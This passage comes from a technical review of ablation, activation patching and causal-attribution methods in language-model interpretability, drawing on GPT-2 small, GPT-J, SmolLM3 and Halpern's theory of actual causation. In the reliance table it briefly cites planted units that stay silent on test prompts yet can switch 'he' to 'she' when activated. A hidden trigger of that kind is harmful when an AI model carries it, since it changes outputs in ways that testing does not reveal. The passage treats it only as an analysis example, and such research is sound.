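In image classifiers, the two kinds of fragility tend to occur together. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on randomly relabelled images, which the networks could only memorize. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels, both when the researchers ablated more units and when they added noise to every unit. Even among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst.

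Dropout gave only limited protection against ablation. Networks that had memorized random labels tolerated ablation up to about the fraction of units that dropout had removed in training, then deteriorated quickly. This was expected, because a network can survive the loss of, for example, 20 percent of its units by keeping just enough copies of each piece of information. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity using averages over a group of examples, made networks more robust to ablation.

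For language models, there is more evidence about sensitivity than about concentration. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Without noise, the models kept improving with more training, but after enough training, a model trained for longer could perform worse than one trained for less time when both received the same noise.

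Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, question whether the amount of data is responsible. They studied the damage from quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, this damage stayed nearly constant over trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate, the size of each training step, began to fall. In their own experiments, models with 160 million parameters ended with similar damage whether they trained on 10 billion or 100 billion tokens.

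Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer an explanation based on sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss as the weights change. If the loss along one direction is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to

$$w-\eta\lambda w=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w.$$

The weight settles only if $\lambda<2/\eta$, so training with a high learning rate can't stay in a region where the loss curves more steeply than this. Cutting the rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold, so the model can settle where the same change to its weights raises the loss more. Rofin and colleagues caution that language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, for which nobody has proved this account.

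The two sets of results may be compatible. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every controlled run, so its final value can't explain why longer training increased sensitivity. But they lowered it gradually, so longer runs included more steps at low rates. Developers can also influence sensitivity directly. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that averaging the weights of several training runs reduced quantization damage, and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes training small models with a method designed to avoid sharp regions.

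Much less is known about how training concentrates function. Some heads in Michel and colleagues' translation model became dispensable only later in training, which made the model less uniform. Instruction tuning did not move the super weights in the models that Yu and colleagues checked. Garcia found that the gap between the replacement and interchange tests grew as two Pythia models trained. This may be because the layers' functions grew more distinct, but a general rise in sensitivity could also make replacement more harmful.

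The same ambiguity affects any study that tracks a head's ablation effect through training. If the effect rises from 0.02 to 0.10 nats, the model may have come to rely more on the head, or it may have become more sensitive to any change. Running a size-matched null at each checkpoint would help to separate the two. The experiments on sensitivity can't separate them, because they perturbed weights, and sensitivity to changes in activations may develop differently during training.

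## Can a model use a component that it can lose at no cost?

The three main name movers in GPT-2 small directly contribute nearly all of its margin for the right name, yet ablating them reduces the margin only slightly. So a model can make heavy use of components and still perform almost as well without them. Whether it "relies" on them depends on the sense of the word, and researchers use at least four.

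### Four senses of reliance

- *Contribution:* the component's output helps to produce the answer while the model runs normally.
- *Necessity:* performance falls after an ablation, with all other weights frozen.
- *Sufficiency:* the component's signal is enough to produce the behaviour, for example when a researcher inserts it into a run on another input.
- *Necessity after retraining:* performance stays lower even after the rest of the network has trained without the component.

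An ablation directly tests only necessity, and for any two of the four, one can hold without the other. The last case in the table comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), in which Hase, Bansal and colleagues changed facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

| Present | Absent | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Necessity | The three name movers in GPT-2 small |
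| Sufficiency | Contribution | Liu and Chen planted units that stay silent on every test prompt, but activating them can change "he" to "she" |
| Necessity | Sufficiency | Ablating head 8.6 of GPT-2 small lowers the name margin by 1.21 logits, but restoring its output in a run on altered prompts changes the margin by only −0.02 |
| Necessity | Necessity after retraining | Zeroing a super weight cripples OLMo-1B, but training a small patch to the same matrix recovers about 93 percent of the lost performance |
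| Contribution | Necessity after retraining | One image classifier has a unit that helps it recognize bedrooms, but classifiers trained without such selective units can do equally well |
| Sufficiency | Necessity after retraining | Restoring the outputs of a few MLP blocks can bring back a fact in GPT-J, but Hase and colleagues could write a new answer into almost any MLP block |

The GPT-J case is the least direct, because Hase and colleagues overwrote facts and did not retrain the model without the original blocks.

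### Causes that make no difference

An ablation tests whether the prediction would have been as good without the component. Courts also use this kind of "but-for" test, as Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on such counterfactuals in 1973. He later revised it radically because of doubts about how it handled preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

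In the standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test, although it obviously caused the bottle to break. If both rocks had hit at the same moment, and each could have shattered the bottle alone, the breaking would have been overdetermined. Overdetermining causes, according to the standard usage described in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), contribute to an effect without being necessary for it.

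Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applied both ideas to neural networks. He treats backup heads as preemption, with the name movers as Suzy and the backups as Billy. (The fit is imperfect, since several supposed backups already respond to the name movers in the intact model.)

Overdetermination can arise when a later unit is close to its maximum activation. Suppose that two components each add 8 to the input $z$ of a unit with a bias of −4 and an activation of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The activation is almost 1 with both components, 0.98 with one and 0.02 with neither. Ablating either component alone has almost no effect, even though no other component compensates for the loss.

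Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of overdetermination in large language models, where separate contributions usually add up. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small a year later look like examples. Preemption is easier to search for than overdetermination, because methods such as conditional co-ablation can start from a component already known to matter, and in overdetermination there may be no such component. Mueller also warns that if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will tend to miss the more redundant kinds.

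### Holding the backup at its usual output

Halpern gives a definition of an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of one particular event, that gets Suzy and Billy right. An output $X=x$ is an actual cause of an outcome under these conditions:

1. Both $X=x$ and the outcome occurred.
2. For some set of other variables, holding them at their actual values and changing $X$ to another value would have prevented the outcome.
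3. If $X$ stands for several variables together, no smaller group of them meets the other conditions.

To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. Halpern does not let us suppose in this test that Billy never threw, since he did. Billy's throw wasn't a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

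A component with a backup works the same way. Suppose that the model's margin for the right answer is $-1+a+b$, where component A normally outputs $a=2$ and its backup outputs $b=2-a$. In the intact model, the backup outputs 0 and the margin is 1. Ablating A sets $a$ to 0 and raises the backup's output to 2, so the margin is still 1. But if a researcher ablates A and holds the backup at 0, its output in the intact run, the margin falls to −1 and the answer changes. A was therefore an actual cause of the right answer.

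Gong and colleagues ran almost this experiment when they ablated the name movers and held the backup heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The direct effect is the extreme case, since it holds every later component fixed.

Being an actual cause doesn't make a component useful, however. Suppose instead that the margin is $1+a-c$, where A again outputs 2 and a later component cancels it by outputting $c=a$. These are the margins in the two cases:

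| Later component | Intact | A ablated | A ablated, later component held | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs A up | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cancels A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Halpern's definition counts A as a cause of the right answer in both rows. But in the bottom row, the model would do just as well with both components removed. Ablating A while holding the later component fixed hurts performance because the later component subtracts a signal that is no longer there. Only the joint ablation distinguishes the two cases, so showing that the model benefits from A requires that experiment as well.

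What counts as a cause under this definition also depends on which values a variable can take. If the backup could output −2 as well as 0 and 2, changing it to −2 would make the margin −1, and the backup's usual 0 would count as a cause too. Halpern's causal models specify the possible values of every variable, so anyone applying the definition to a network must decide whether to allow values that no natural input produces. This is the same problem as choosing a replacement value for an ablation.

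Halpern's example of overdetermination is a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either is enough to burn the forest down. The two events together are a cause of the fire, and each is only part of that cause. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. The definition therefore distinguishes redundant components from components that are both needed.

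It also applies to a model that gets an answer right by a wide margin. In an election won by 17 votes to 2, switching any one vote would not have changed the result, but switching eight of the winner's votes would have reversed it, so each of the 17 voters was part of a cause. Similarly, many heads can each be part of the cause of a confident answer, even though ablating any one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

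Whether something counts as a full cause can depend on how detailed the description is. Halpern adds a variable to the forest-fire example that records whether the match alone started the fire. Its actual value is "no". If we hold that value fixed and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a full cause. In a network, we could similarly include a later neuron that responds only when one head is active and the other isn't. Two researchers could then disagree about a head just because one described the network in terms of heads and the other included neurons.

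### Inserting a value and removing it

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities even when components neither interact nor repair one another. In his idealized model, several "carriers" each add a number to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Let $c_i(A)$ and $c_i(B)$ be what carrier $i$ adds on two matched inputs. During a run on input B, the two interventions change the score by

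$$\text{patching from A: } c_i(A)-c_i(B),\qquad \text{removal: } -c_i(B).$$

The effect of patching a carrier depends on how much the carrier differs between the inputs, while the effect of removing it depends on its level on input B. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. Suppose two carriers each add 1 to the score on input A and −0.5 on input B, and a positive score means "yes". The score on input A is 2, so the answer is "yes".

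| Run on input B | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Carrier 1 patched from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Carrier 1 removed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

The same holds for carrier 2. Inserting either carrier's value from input A flips the decision, but removing either one doesn't. The example also works for any larger number of carriers if we add a suitable constant to the score.

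Khemais attributes this to redundancy, which is true of the decision, because one carrier is enough to keep the score negative. But it isn't true of the score, because each removal halves it. If the score is the log odds of "yes", each removal raises the loss on the answer "no" by 0.16 nats. A researcher who only counted changed answers would miss this increase.

Setting the carrier to 0 leaves a dose of one third by Ahmad and colleagues' measure. But the decision also stays the same at a dose of 0, where the score is −0.25.

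The two tests can also differ the other way round. If a carrier adds −3 to the score on both inputs, patching it doesn't change the score, but removing it raises the score by 3.

Khemais found a similar combination in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Patching in activations from another input at one location moved the output further than running the model on that other input did, yet removing the component there left most answers correct. He removed components by editing weights, which for a single component has the same effect as deleting the same part of its output during the run. His idealized model was less accurate for ablations in which the components interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across 39 ablations.

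Mueller recommends doing both kinds of test, much as Chen and colleagues later did to find their gates. However, inserting a high activation can make a component affect the output when the model wasn't using it.

### Heads that a model does better without

Some ablations improve performance. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* describes a search for attention heads whose removal has this effect in three models with about 3 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers zeroed each head separately on a set of practice problems and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried every set of up to three of these heads, chose the best set, and tested it on new problems. In SmolLM3, zeroing that set raised arithmetic accuracy on 1,000 new problems from 70.4 to 83.5 percent.

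All 12 combinations of model and task improved, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The smaller gains are less certain. For instance, SmolLM3's improvement of 1.6 points on a programming test is 8 problems out of 500. The arithmetic gain is far too large to be luck, and selection can't explain it, because the new problems weren't used to choose the heads.

SmolLM3's answers depended on those heads, since many answers changed without them, but the heads didn't improve its performance on these problems. If "reliance" means that the model needs a component to do well, SmolLM3 did not rely on these heads for arithmetic.

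It may have relied on them for something else. The paper gives a toy example in which training produces a harmful head even though it finds the best possible weights overall. A signal $U$, equal to +1 or −1, appears in the inputs of two tasks. Task A requires the model to ignore $U$, while task B requires it to add $aU$ to its answer. The model has to use the same coefficient for $U$ in both tasks, and the best compromise is $a/2$. The researchers prove that gradient descent from small random weights concentrates this conflicting signal in particular heads. If $a=2$ and one head carries all of it, the squared errors are:

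| Model | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head ablated | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Someone who tested only task A would conclude that the head was a defect. In fact it halves the average error over both tasks.

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, the copy-suppression head, similarly hurts performance on indirect object identification but helps on web text. The researchers don't claim that a conflict between tasks explains the gains in SmolLM3. A head could also lower accuracy while preventing overconfidence, or affect the form of an answer more than the arithmetic. Measuring the ablated model's loss on ordinary text and its accuracy on other tasks would show what gets worse in exchange for the extra 13 points.

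### Where a fact is and where to change it

Hase and colleagues tested whether the place where an intervention locates a fact is also the best place to change it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They located each fact by causal tracing, which involved adding noise to the subject, restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks and recording how much of the answer's probability returned. They then used ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one MLP block's output matrix, to make the model give a false answer instead.

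The tracing results barely helped predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

Those percentages exaggerate the failure somewhat. Edits achieved on average more than 96 percent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. In those tests the layer explained much less of the variance, 58.5 percent on average over all the combinations of method and edit, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

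They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. An edit at one layer can then override what the model has gathered at others. If so, tracing can correctly show where the intact model carries the information without showing where an edit will work, and a successful edit isn't evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, suggest how an edit could succeed in a block that never held the fact. Their argument concerns patching along one direction in a component's activations. They illustrate it with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden units and then copies $x$ to the output:

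$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad \text{output}=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. If we run the network on $x=1$ and patch from $x=5$ along the direction that combines the first two units equally, each of them rises by 2. The hidden units become $(3,2,1)$ and the output is $2\times2+1=5$. Patching the third unit would have given the same output, but this patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

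They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, in an MLP block that earlier work had left out of the circuit for indirect object identification. Patching the whole block between sentences with the names in opposite orders increased the margin for the right name by 8 percent. Patching one trained direction within the block removed 46.7 percent of the margin. After they took out the part of the direction that the block's output matrix ignores, patching the rest removed only 13.5 percent. They concluded that most of the effect came from activating a dormant pathway.

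*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the stripping test to the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, and that unit fails too. The part of its direction that affects the output is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and patching along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 percent of the original effect. Wu and colleagues regard such results as facts about the geometry of representations and reject the word "illusion". They also point out that the trained direction in GPT-2 small changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure.

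The reply shows that the stripping test is unreliable. But the comparison with the whole block doesn't depend on that test and is the better evidence that the block doesn't normally pass on the order of the names. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything, so a part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

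The toy network is linear, so the separate effects add up exactly to the effect of changing the whole input, which is 4. Patching the third unit raises the output by 4, and so does patching the combined direction. Patching the remaining direction, which moves the first two units in opposite ways, lowers it by 4. The combined direction does affect the output, but when the network runs normally, the remaining direction cancels its effect.

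The method used to find a direction can also inflate its effect. In one example from *Whose Effect Is It?*, a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The usual training objective rewards larger effects without limit. Training directions to match the effect of replacing the input instead removed most of the excess across 14 models. A large effect from a trained direction is therefore good evidence that the direction can control the answer, but weak evidence of how much it contributes in the intact model.

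### What an ablation can establish

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. The simple model must give the right result for interventions as well as for ordinary inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that an ablation study needs a simple model with only three variables: the input $x$, the output $Y$, and a switch $Z$ that is 1 during the ablation. Then

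$$Y=\begin{cases}\text{the predicted degraded output} & \text{if } Z=1 \text{ and } x \text{ is an affected input},\\ \text{the intact network's output} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The ablation confirms this description if the network makes the predicted errors on the affected inputs and behaves normally on all others. This standard is more demanding than a rise in average loss, because the researcher has to specify both the errors and the inputs.

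The simple model has no variable for the concept that the component supposedly represents. Geiger and colleagues therefore conclude that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept, but can't show how. To show how a model uses grammatical number, for instance, the simple model would need a variable with the values "singular" and "plural". Copying the relevant activation from a plural sentence into a singular one should then produce a plural verb.

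An ablation that has no effect doesn't clearly show even whether the model uses the component. A simple causal model in which $Z$ doesn't influence $Y$ describes the result perfectly, but such a model would also describe the result of removing Suzy's throw, which did break the bottle. The conclusion also applies only to the replacement value and the inputs that the researcher tried.
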